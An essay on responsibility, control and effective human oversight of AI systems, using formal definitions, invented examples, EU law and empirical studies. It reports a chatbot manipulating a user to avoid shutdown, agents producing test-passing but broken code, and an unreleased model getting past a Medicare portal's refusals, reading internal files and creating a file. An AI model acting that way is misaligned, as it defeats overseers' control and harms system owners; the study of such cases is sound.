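Many people would rather say that she is to blame for the collision because it results from an earlier choice that was blameworthy. This view leads to a regress. If she did not know what the radio was for, we have to look for an even earlier fault that explains why she did not know, and so on. Some philosophers conclude from this that people are seldom to blame for anything they do in ignorance.

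Others stop the regress by judging people on what they should have known. On this view, a driver who never thought about the radio is to blame if a reasonable driver would have kept it on. Critics object that she may never have seen any reason to act differently.

Whichever view is right, it may not settle whether the driver had control. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza separate an epistemic condition on responsibility, which covers the excuse of ignorance, from what they suggest calling the control condition. If they are right, we can excuse the driver without concluding that she lacked control over what happened to the car.

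Chockler and Halpern's formula can express the should-have-known view because it can be applied to different sets of beliefs. In their example, a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies of its side effects. The doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, so his blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. But the side effects are well documented, and a lawyer might argue that he should have known about them and checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs she should have had and even her beliefs after the event, and their formula does not determine which to use.

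Naumov and Tao's 2018 definition cannot express the difference, because the story starts at the junction and leaves out how the driver came to be ignorant. The first of the three axioms above implies that anyone who is to blame knew beforehand that she would be, so no one can be blamed for what she merely should have known.

Their 2025 definition covers the whole path. Before the driver switched off the radio, she had a plan that was sure to work, which was to leave it on and act on the signal, so she is responsible for the collision. This resembles tracing the blame back to an earlier choice, except that the choice need not have been wrong. She would still be responsible if she had switched off the radio to listen for an ambulance.

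*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) calls an agent *inexcusably* responsible for an outcome if she could have prevented it with a different strategy that *dominates* her own, meaning that it avoids the outcome in every case where hers does. That strategy need not be sure to work. The paper's agents are uncertain about what the environment will do, so we have to treat the truck's speed as the environment's choice.

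At the junction, neither speeding up nor slowing down dominates the other, so the driver has an excuse. But she has no excuse if she switches the radio off and slows down, because keeping it on and obeying it dominates that plan. The dominance still holds if the truck might skid into her whatever she does. No plan is then sure to prevent a collision, so she is no longer responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, but she still has no excuse under the dominance test.

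The verdicts on two drivers who slow down in front of a slow truck, both thinking the odds even, are:

| | Radio broke without her noticing | She switched the radio off |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome happened and she had a strategy to prevent it** | To blame | To blame |
| **Yazdanpanah and colleagues, formula as written** | Responsible | Responsible |
| **Naumov and Tao, 2018, with knowledge** | Not to blame | Not to blame |
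| **Naumov and Tao, 2025** | Not responsible | Responsible |
| **De Giacomo and colleagues, inexcusable responsibility** | Not responsible | Responsible |
| **Chockler and Halpern, her actual beliefs** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Chockler and Halpern, beliefs she should have had** | 1/2 | 1 |

The verdicts of the 2025 definition and the dominance test depend on which earlier choices the model includes. Staying at home would also have guaranteed no collision. If the model includes that option, both drivers are responsible, and so is anyone who has had an accident she could have avoided by not going out. To get the verdicts in the table, a modeller has to include the radio and leave out staying at home, which means deciding beforehand which precautions we can fairly expect of a driver.

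## What humans must know to control an AI-run system

The driver at the junction had two options, and neither was sure to save her. People who supervise AI systems can often switch the system off instead, and a good off switch can make up for much that they don't know. An off switch is one kind of *lever*, which here means any way of intervening in a system that a person has both the authority and the physical ability to use. Vetoes and settings are also levers.

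### An operator who cannot see the fault

In an invented example, an AI system fills repeat prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. On any morning it may be working correctly, or it may have fault 1, which makes the doses too high, or fault 2, which makes them too low. The operator's screen shows only how many prescriptions the system has filled, so she cannot tell which of the three states it is in.

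She can leave the system alone, stop it, or apply one of two fixes. Fix 1 lowers every dose and fix 2 raises every dose, so either fix does harm unless the system has the matching fault. If she stops the system, the pharmacists fill the prescriptions by hand, which is slow but safe.

| | Leave it | Stop it | Apply fix 1 | Apply fix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Runs correctly | No service, no harm | Harm | Harm |
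| **Fault 1** | Harm | No service, no harm | Runs correctly | Harm |
| **Fault 2** | Harm | No service, no harm | Harm | Runs correctly |

The operator controls whether patients come to harm, because stopping the system prevents harm in every row. She does not control whether the system runs correctly. She knows that each row has an act that would make it run correctly, but no single act does so in all three rows.

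So whether she controls the system depends on the goal. She can ensure that one is met but not the other, just as the robber who may leave the vault can keep the safe shut but cannot be sure of opening it.

To prevent harm, she needs to know only that the button stops the system and that the pharmacists can cope without it. She doesn't need to know what the faults are. If engineers discovered fifty more, she could still prevent harm just as easily.

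The operator needs to know that the stop button stops the system. If she suspects that it may only close her screen while the system keeps running, she no longer knows how to prevent harm, and she is in the same position as the robber at a keypad that may not work.

### A worse lever and a better view

Now suppose the same system also serves patients at night, when no pharmacist is on duty. If she stops it, some patients go without their medicine, so every row in the column for stopping contains harm. She knows as much as she did in the daytime, but she can no longer control whether patients come to harm.

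An operator who must decide at night whether to stop a hospital's AI system, without knowing whether it is faulty, can only compare risks. If a faulty system would harm ten patients and stopping the system would harm one, she should leave it running as long as the chance of a fault is below 10%. She may be right to do so every night and still harm ten patients on one of them.

Suppose it is daytime again, when stopping is safe, and she has a monitor. A lamp lights up whenever the doses differ from what the doctors ordered, but it does not show whether they are too high or too low. She can now leave the system alone while the lamp is off and stop it when the lamp is on. This plan never does harm. She could already prevent harm without the lamp, but now she can also keep the system running whenever it is working correctly.

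The same lamp is much less use at night. When it lights up, stopping does harm, and each fix does harm in one of the two states she still cannot tell apart. She could regain control in two ways. A lamp with a different colour for each fault would show her which fix to apply. Alternatively, the engineers could add a button that restores last week's version of the system, which they know to be sound. This button would cure either fault, so she would not have to tell them apart. (The reset button on the alarm clock works in the same way.)

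A person therefore controls a goal if she knows of one plan that reaches it in every state she cannot rule out. This can require much less knowledge than understanding the system. With the two-coloured lamp, the operator controls whether the system runs correctly, even if she has no idea why the doses go wrong. Understanding is also not enough for control, since the engineer who wrote the software may know exactly how each fault arises, but if he has to work from the operator's original screen, he controls no more than she did with it.

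Time also helps, because in the daytime she can stop the system, compare a few of its prescriptions with the doctors' orders, and then apply the right fix. So she knows how to get the system running correctly by noon, even though she doesn't know how to keep it running correctly all morning.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Laws and guidelines often require "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight of AI without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to supply a definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that a person is effective in it if and only if she meets four conditions:

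- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, in particular what to do and when to do it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind cannot help wandering does not meet this condition.
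- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system might use an override to do the opposite.

The first three conditions together are their definition of moral responsibility, so they sum up effective oversight as responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be ignorant of some aspects of her situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. They leave open how much is enough, arguing that different settings require different amounts of knowledge. One way to make the condition precise, at least where a guarantee is necessary, is to require a single plan that works in all the states she cannot tell apart.

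The test also casts doubt on whether an overseer must know when to act. In their description, an overseer who can reliably reduce a risk knows both that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The daytime operator without a lamp never knows whether a risk is imminent, yet she can prevent harm every day by stopping the system. She needs to know when to act only because she also wants the service the system provides. An overseer whose sole task was to prevent harm, and who had a harmless way to stop the system, would not need to know this.

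*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this account and divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It lists three preconditions of monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. She may fail to tell a faulty system from a sound one because there is no warning lamp, because the lamp is behind her, or because she mistakes it for a low-paper warning. These failures have different remedies, but a logical model does not separate them, since it represents only whether she can tell two states apart.

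An overseer can intervene only if she is capable of it, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Time pressure can undermine both her knowledge and her causal power. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn what she needs to know, and that an override available for only a split second may give her no causal power at all.

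Gaube and colleagues also expect several people to share oversight. For an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can overrule the tool on one patient's scan, a clinical safety officer can track its errors over time, and a committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients. None of them needs to know everything, but they must share information, and each must know which part of the job is hers. When the researchers tried out their planning template on a hiring system, they found a risk that its two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

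They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also report that explanations of how an AI system reached its output do not guarantee that people will understand it or be able to intervene reliably. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on how people supervising a system judge their own responsibility, similarly cautions that decision support can improve what overseers know, but designers must also leave them a meaningful choice.

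### Interventions short of stopping

Stopping a system is a crude way to control it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues for more precise ways to intervene. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary, unplanned change after which the system resumes its work. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while a group of small children walks past. If she sees that the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, she might take the wheel or tell the car to keep a greater distance this time.

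Herrmann holds that people can intervene only if they can find out where an intervention is possible, how far it is useful and what effect it will have. He also thinks that the driver should know why the car is heading for the tree. The car's sensors may be unable to detect the soil, a camera may be dirty, or the car may be misreading good data.

She does not need to know which of the three causes is at work to save this tree, because taking the wheel works in all three cases. She needs to know the cause to protect the next tree, because cleaning the camera helps if it is dirty but not if the car misreads what it sees. So the knowledge Herrmann asks for is more than she needs to control where the car goes this afternoon, but about right for controlling how it parks from now on.

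He also values interventions as experiments. For example, an AI system warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. She deliberately ignores the warning, with a spare pump ready, to test whether the system's predictions are reliable. Because the spare limits the harm if the pump fails, she can learn by trial and error, like a robber at a safe that tolerates wrong codes. Without a spare, she may never find out whether the warnings are reliable, because when she replaces a pump in time, she can't tell whether it would have failed.

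### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in a debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may justly hold her responsible for them.

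Tracking does not require a lever. If the prescription system shut itself down whenever its doses went wrong, it would respond to the pharmacists' reasons even with nobody at the screen. The original system keeps handing out wrong doses until somebody stops it, so it fails this condition. The operator can nevertheless prevent the harm. (One could avoid this result by counting her as part of the system.)

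The tracing condition requires knowledge, but someone other than the operator can have it. An engineer on another continent who understood the faults and accepted responsibility for them would meet the condition, even though she could do nothing on the morning the doses went wrong. The condition therefore identifies someone who can answer for an outcome but may not have been able to steer it.

### Vigilant overseers

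Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what it takes for a person to stay in control of whether an AI system shuts down. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a user talking. It might steer the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, or it might respond to her request by opening a new window. They lay down three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The system shuts down properly whenever she asks.
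- **Vigilance.** She asks whenever the information she has implies that shutting down would be better for her, on average, than letting the system go on.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would leave her, on average, no worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

If all three hold, she is on average no worse off than the neutral level. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide the situations she may be in according to the information she has. In some of them, letting the system go on is worse on average than shutting it down.
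2. In those situations she asks it to shut down, because she is vigilant, and it does so, because it is obedient. She therefore gets exactly what shutting down gives her.
3. In every other situation, what she gets is on average at least as good as shutting down.
4. Overall, then, she does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution puts that at 0 or more.

A vigilant person may know very little. Carey and Everitt note that somebody who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, and that more information about what the system will do lets her ask less often. Suppose the prescription system works correctly on 90% of days, and a day of correct doses is worth 1, a day of wrong doses −20 and a day with the system stopped 0. Without the lamp, leaving the system on is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 a day on average, so a vigilant operator stops it every day and gets 0. With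 the lamp, she stops it only on the one day in ten when it would give wrong doses, and gets 0.9 on average.

If the penalty for wrong doses is reduced to 5, leaving the system on is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 even without a lamp. A vigilant operator may then never stop it, in which case patients get wrong doses on one day in ten. Vigilance guarantees her a good average, given what she knows. A stricter test requires a single plan that works in every state, and she would pass it for "no harm" only by stopping the system every day.

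The caution condition is needed because a system could otherwise avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable, so that a vigilant user would have no reason to ask for a shutdown. The prescription system is in this position at night, although nobody planned it. The operator can watch it closely, but the more patients depend on it, the more likely a fault must be before she should stop it.

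A person can also get what she wants from a system she does not control. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, works out what she really wants, and does that instead. She is content with the result. But if she changed her mind and wanted only to be obeyed, the chatbot would still do the reverse of what she said. They prove that a system continues to serve a person through any such change of mind that does not undermine her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

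These definitions are harder to apply. To check vigilance and caution directly, a system would need to know what its user really values, and if it knew that, it would hardly need her instructions.

### An assistant with information of its own

The case for a system always waiting for permission is less clear when it knows things its user does not. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or switch it off. The person knows everything the robot knows, and the robot is unsure what she wants, so it never does better by bypassing her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows.

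In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either old code written for 1.0 or new code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0, and otherwise it is worth:

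| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average value over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The improvement comes from old code on version 1.0. That code works well, but the user would have blocked it because she could not tell it from code that would crash her computer.

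The assistant has exactly the same aims as she does, and both of them do best on average if it acts without asking her half the time. But she then loses a guarantee. If the assistant always asked, she could make sure that no code ran by refusing. When it doesn't always ask, she can only trust that it shares her aims and has understood the table.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run the code only when it matched her computer, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that in any such game, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to the user without loss. Likewise, if the user can pass on everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to ask.

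One might therefore expect an assistant to ask more often as its user learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a second version of the game there are three operating systems and two types of code, again all equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should ask only about type B and run type A without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. If it also asked about type A, she would decide by version alone, approving type A on version 1.1, where its payoff is −2, and blocking it on version 1.0, where its payoff is 1.

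If a user and an assistant both reason perfectly, better information can never lower the best average result they can reach, but it can make the assistant defer either more or less. The same is true of letting them exchange a few more messages. If the user does not consider why the assistant is asking her, however, giving her more information can lower their average result.

These results show that "defer to the human" and "do what is best for her" can conflict when each side has private information, even if nobody has bad motives. They assume that the assistant shares the user's aims completely, that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision and that both know the rules of the game. They do not predict how a real AI system will treat its off switch.

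### What European law requires

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the article's more detailed requirements from the text of 2024, shortly before its final adoption. As far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

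- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as *automation bias*;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

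The first and third items concern knowledge, and the last two concern ways to intervene. The law does not require overseers to understand every detail of the system, and it does not clearly require them to be able to repair it. But the system must be able to stop "in a safe state", which means that stopping it must cause no harm, as is the case for the prescription system in the daytime. A button that halted the same system at night, with no arrangement for the patients, would not clearly meet this requirement.

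Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but the requirement to understand a system's limitations leaves much to interpretation. The list also covers the system's output but omits its input, which overseers may need to understand just as much. Technical standards are supposed to fill some of these gaps, and the courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

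None of this applies yet. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU laws regulate.

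### Asking another AI

An overseer who cannot tell two faults apart may ask another AI system which one has occurred. She is then in the same position as the robber taking advice by telephone, and her safety depends on what she lets that system change.

The daytime operator can add an adviser to her lamp without any risk of harm if she stops the system whenever either of them reports a fault. A mistaken or even malicious adviser can then make her lose some days of service but cannot injure a patient. She loses this guarantee if she lets the adviser persuade her to ignore the lamp or to apply a fix instead of stopping. After that, even very accurate advice is not worth following if the possible harm is large enough, as with the robber's display that was sometimes wrong.

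Advice is also less useful when the adviser shares the weaknesses of the system it judges. If both read doses from the same corrupted database, for example, the adviser will be wrong just when the operator needs it, even if it is reliable on other days.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that an AI system's verdict should not entirely replace people's own reasons, even when the system has proved more reliable than they are. The argument for replacement is that if the system outperforms you, mixing in your own judgement can only make you less accurate. Lange rejects replacement partly because the system may have missed something its user knows. Since its reasoning is opaque and its record good, the user may wrongly assume that it has already taken her reasons into account.

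He proposes that she should treat its output as one strong reason among others. In practice, she should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or repeatedly makes errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
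- She has evidence of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

The operator could check most of these without understanding either machine. She may find out that nobody tested the adviser on children's doses, or that it missed fault 2 twice last month. A pharmacist may contradict it, or a patient may phone to say that his tablets look wrong. The patient's call is the hardest case, because she has to judge whether the adviser already had this information. If an error comes without such a warning, under Lange's default she should follow the bad advice. His account is about what it is reasonable to believe, and a reasonable belief may still be too uncertain to risk a patient's life on.

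Carey and Everitt suggest other ways AI systems might keep people vigilant. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of an overseer, or training could reward a system for spelling out the consequences of what it proposes. Researchers could also use tools that examine a model's inner workings to detect lies. Carey and Everitt expect that some existing methods will not meet their own definition, which requires an overseer to be vigilant with certainty.

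### Rules in place of understanding

Overseers with good rules may need neither understanding nor advice. An aircraft crew, for example, can follow the checklist for an engine fire without working out the fire's chemistry. Gaube and colleagues similarly allow organisations to decide on some interventions in advance, through policies, guidelines and standards.

The prescription system could have a rule like this: "If the lamp is on, stop the system. Compare ten prescriptions with the doctors' orders. If the doses are too high, apply fix 1, and if they are too low, apply fix 2." An operator who follows it can get the system running correctly by noon, and she only needs to read a lamp and compare numbers. The people who wrote the rule have already checked that it works in each state. She has know-how as long as she has good reason to believe they checked it properly.

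Engineers can also build limits into the system itself. A cap on doses would prevent the worst harm from fault 1 whatever the operator did, even if she never noticed the fault, but it would not help against fault 2.

But a rule covers only the states that the people who wrote it thought of. Carey and Everitt mention that shutting down an AI system may be ineffective if the system has passed its work to other agents. If the prescription system had done this, the operator would follow the rule perfectly and the wrong doses would keep arriving. She would not learn of the problem from the rule, but someone who understood how the system worked might think to look for it.

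Tests also go out of date, because the performance of AI systems can drift and their developers replace them with new versions. A written procedure that worked for an operator in March may not work in June. Somebody has to notice the change, which is why Gaube and colleagues want people who follow the system over weeks as well as people who watch it from minute to minute.

A simple rule such as "when in doubt, stop" is the best protection against faults that nobody has foreseen, because it does not depend on a list of them. But the rule works only if stopping is harmless, and that can change without anyone touching the system. For example, if pharmacies lay off the people who used to fill prescriptions by hand, stopping the system that replaced them could leave patients without medicine.

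## What studies of human overseers have found

The operator of the prescription system is invented, so it is easy to say which states she can tell apart. Researchers who study real overseers have to work this out from experiments, interviews and company records. An overseer who fails to prevent harm may have had no lever that worked, or may not have known that it was time to use one or which one to use. The harm alone seldom shows which of these happened.

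### A drone and six actions

The experiment in *Don't blame me* partly separates them. The researchers recruited 280 people through an online platform, kept the data of 274, and had each of them supervise a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. The task required no experience with drones. Each flight was a 40-second video from the drone's camera, with icons showing the drone's condition. After thirty seconds something went wrong, such as worsening weather or a broken camera. A sound signalled that the participant should take over, and the icons for the abnormal values lit up. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

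A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. On the first nine flights, the correct action was among those left. On the tenth, some actions looked plausible but all of them crashed the drone, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", "I could have prevented the drone from crashing" and "I understand why the drone crashed".

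People with a single action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also thought they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions.

The researchers report the results as a statistic called H, which compares how the groups rank. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks that goes with the groups:

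| | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions on the first nine flights** | 128.88 | 47% |
| **Participant's own responsibility** | 98.87 | 36% |
| **Her causal contribution** | 58.58 | 21% |
| **Time taken to decide** | 28.79 | 11% |
| **Her knowledge** | 18.56 | 7% |
| **The AI system's responsibility** | 11.35 | 4% |

The number of available actions had a large effect on how responsible people felt and a small effect on how much they thought they knew. The difference in ratings of the AI system was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes those ratings as unchanged. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ significantly.

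The AI's help improved decisions only in the group left with a single action. On the first nine flights, those participants could save the drone by pressing the one button that worked, and they were faster and more accurate than everyone else. Greying out two or four of the six actions had no detectable effect. This is surprising, because someone guessing at random would succeed three times as often with two actions as with six. The AI's help probably had no effect in these groups because it removed the most unsuitable actions first. Participants would have ruled these out anyway, and had trouble telling the right action from a plausible wrong one.

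On those nine flights, participants had an action that worked, and a sound signalled when to use it. Those who crashed did not know which action it was. The AI supplied this knowledge only by leaving them nothing to decide, so they were like the robber who types whatever his adviser names. The researchers ask whether anyone should require human oversight if people add so little.

The tenth flight is different because no action could save the drone, so participants in any group who agreed that they could have prevented the crash were wrong. People with several actions probably remembered the buttons they had not pressed and supposed that one of them would have worked. Their feeling of control depended on how many options were on the screen, and would have been the same if one of them had been right.

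The comparison also does not separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having chosen badly. The groups with more actions to choose from chose wrongly more often on the first nine flights, so they had probably crashed more drones before they filled in the questionnaire. The questions were about "the crash of the drone", and someone who had caused three avoidable crashes might well accept more responsibility for the last one.

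Participants rarely rejected every action. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 out of 2,800 decisions, though the paper's discussion gives 44. The researchers suggest that rejecting was a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone either. In the group with only one action, rejecting it was the only way to disagree with the AI, and 22 of the 50 rejections came from that group.

The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and for nine flights they worked with an AI that made no mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether overseers notice when an AI system is wrong, though it is good evidence about how choice affects people's sense of responsibility.

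### Noticing the error

An overseer who has no warning sound must find the error herself. Gaube and colleagues rank three things that oversight can achieve, from the least to the most demanding:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the drone's overseers did.
- **Error detection.** She finds the bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
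- **Synergy.** She overrides the bad outputs and relies on the good ones, ideally so well that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

They cite work by Rieger, by Vaccaro and by their own lead researcher, Gaube, as evidence that people miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively. They also cite Rieger, along with Green and Chen, for the finding that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. An overseer who replaces a correct output with a wrong one is able to change the outcome but doesn't know when to leave it unchanged.

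Engineers and psychologists knew about these problems long before current AI systems. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, including Bainbridge's 1983 work. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey related complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. Human review also became a common safeguard for government algorithms, and in 2022 Ben Green criticised the policies that require it. Gaube and colleagues cite him for the point that people in some settings may be unable to oversee the system at all.

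*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reviews research showing that some kinds of help work. Shang and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations, which tell the user what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result, can improve the decisions people make with AI. Kim and colleagues found that people are less likely to rely too much on AI when it expresses uncertainty in words. However, Schuff and colleagues warn that biases and superficial features can lead people to misinterpret explanations.

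These findings fit together if help works only when it lets users tell good outputs from bad ones. A system that writes "I am not sure" when it is likely to be wrong gives its user a rough warning. If it is equally hesitant about everything, or explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, the user still cannot tell which answers are wrong, however much she reads.

### Developers watching software agents

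Software developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day. These agents plan a task, use tools and change code with little help. Dhanorkar and her colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use them. Sixteen used agents for work at least several times a week, twelve of them daily, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

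The developers' oversight took four forms, which begin well before there is anything to review:

- **A priori control:** setting limits before giving the agent its task.
- **Co-planning:** working out the plan together with the agent.
- **Real-time monitoring:** watching it work.
- **Post hoc review:** checking what it has produced.

The four forms require different knowledge. A developer who prevents an agent from deleting files does not need to notice when it tries. One who watches it work has to recognise the attempt and know how to respond. Reviewing its work afterwards gives her more time, but is no use against an act that cannot be reversed.

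Developers told the interviewers that they had trouble reviewing code written by agents. One way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Test results take seconds to read, and a developer can run the tests without understanding the code. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite studies in which agents produced changes that passed the tests but were functionally broken. A developer who relies on the tests can't tell these changes from working ones. She can still refuse a change, and she knows that she should refuse broken code, but she doesn't know that this code is broken.

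The researchers describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. It may be a reasonable choice, since a developer who read every line would lose much of the time the agent saved her. The interviews do not show how many errors got through, so they cannot establish whether the choice is reasonable. Experienced developers at well-resourced companies probably understand their agents better than most people do, and the researchers expect others to find oversight harder.

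### Twice as many changes to review

Company records cover many more people than interviews can, though in less depth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer asked for a doubling of output in June 2025, measured in merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the shared version.

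The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, adjusting for changes over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

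Reviewing became harder to keep up with. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger than before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

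The flat rates are evidence against the most pessimistic guess, that a company merging so much AI-written code must soon be undoing a large part of it. They are weaker evidence that the reviewers understood what they approved, because developers undo a change only after somebody has noticed a problem. The rates would stay flat if the new code were as good as the old, but also if it were worse and people noticed a smaller share of its faults. Some faults may not have appeared yet. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the records ended.

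The number of changes developers undo can also change while the rate stays flat. If the total number of changes doubles and developers undo the same proportion, they undo about twice as many. Each of the undone changes had passed review by a person or a program.

Reviewers at this company could withhold approval, and each pull request was an occasion to consider doing so. It is unclear whether they knew which changes to refuse. The record of an approval without comment is the same whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or was unable to judge the change and had forty more to get through.

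Any count of approvals has the same problem, including approvals that agents request mid-task, such as before running a command. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. One overseer refuses exactly those 20, while another refuses 20 at random and so approves, on average, 19.6 of the harmful ones. Both approve 98% of requests. Telling the overseers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant harmful requests.

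Research cited by He and colleagues, mostly on other projects, found that reviewers accepted pull requests written by agents less often than other pull requests, although the accepted ones were merged faster. One study they review reports that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. However, a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later had to build on code written with AI help.

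The researchers' own results come from a company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools and let each developer decide when to start using them. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable place for such tools, so other companies may gain less.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Government and company records can sometimes show who knew what on which day. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials say in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the model found a way around the portal's refusals of some of its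 requests.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency concerned, that the agent had used the server's public page to make it carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government described the impact as minor.

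The agent got in before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The table gives what OpenAI could do and knew on four occasions:

| | Had the means to act | Knew it was time to act | Knew which act would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 June: the agent gets in** | Yes | No | Yes, stop the test |
| **After the attack on Hugging Face in July: a review of old tests** | Yes | Knew only that it should look | Yes, search the records |
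| **By 12 August: the breach is on record** | Yes | Knew of the breach, but waited for more facts | Yes, tell the agency |
| **10 September: an email to Australia** | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

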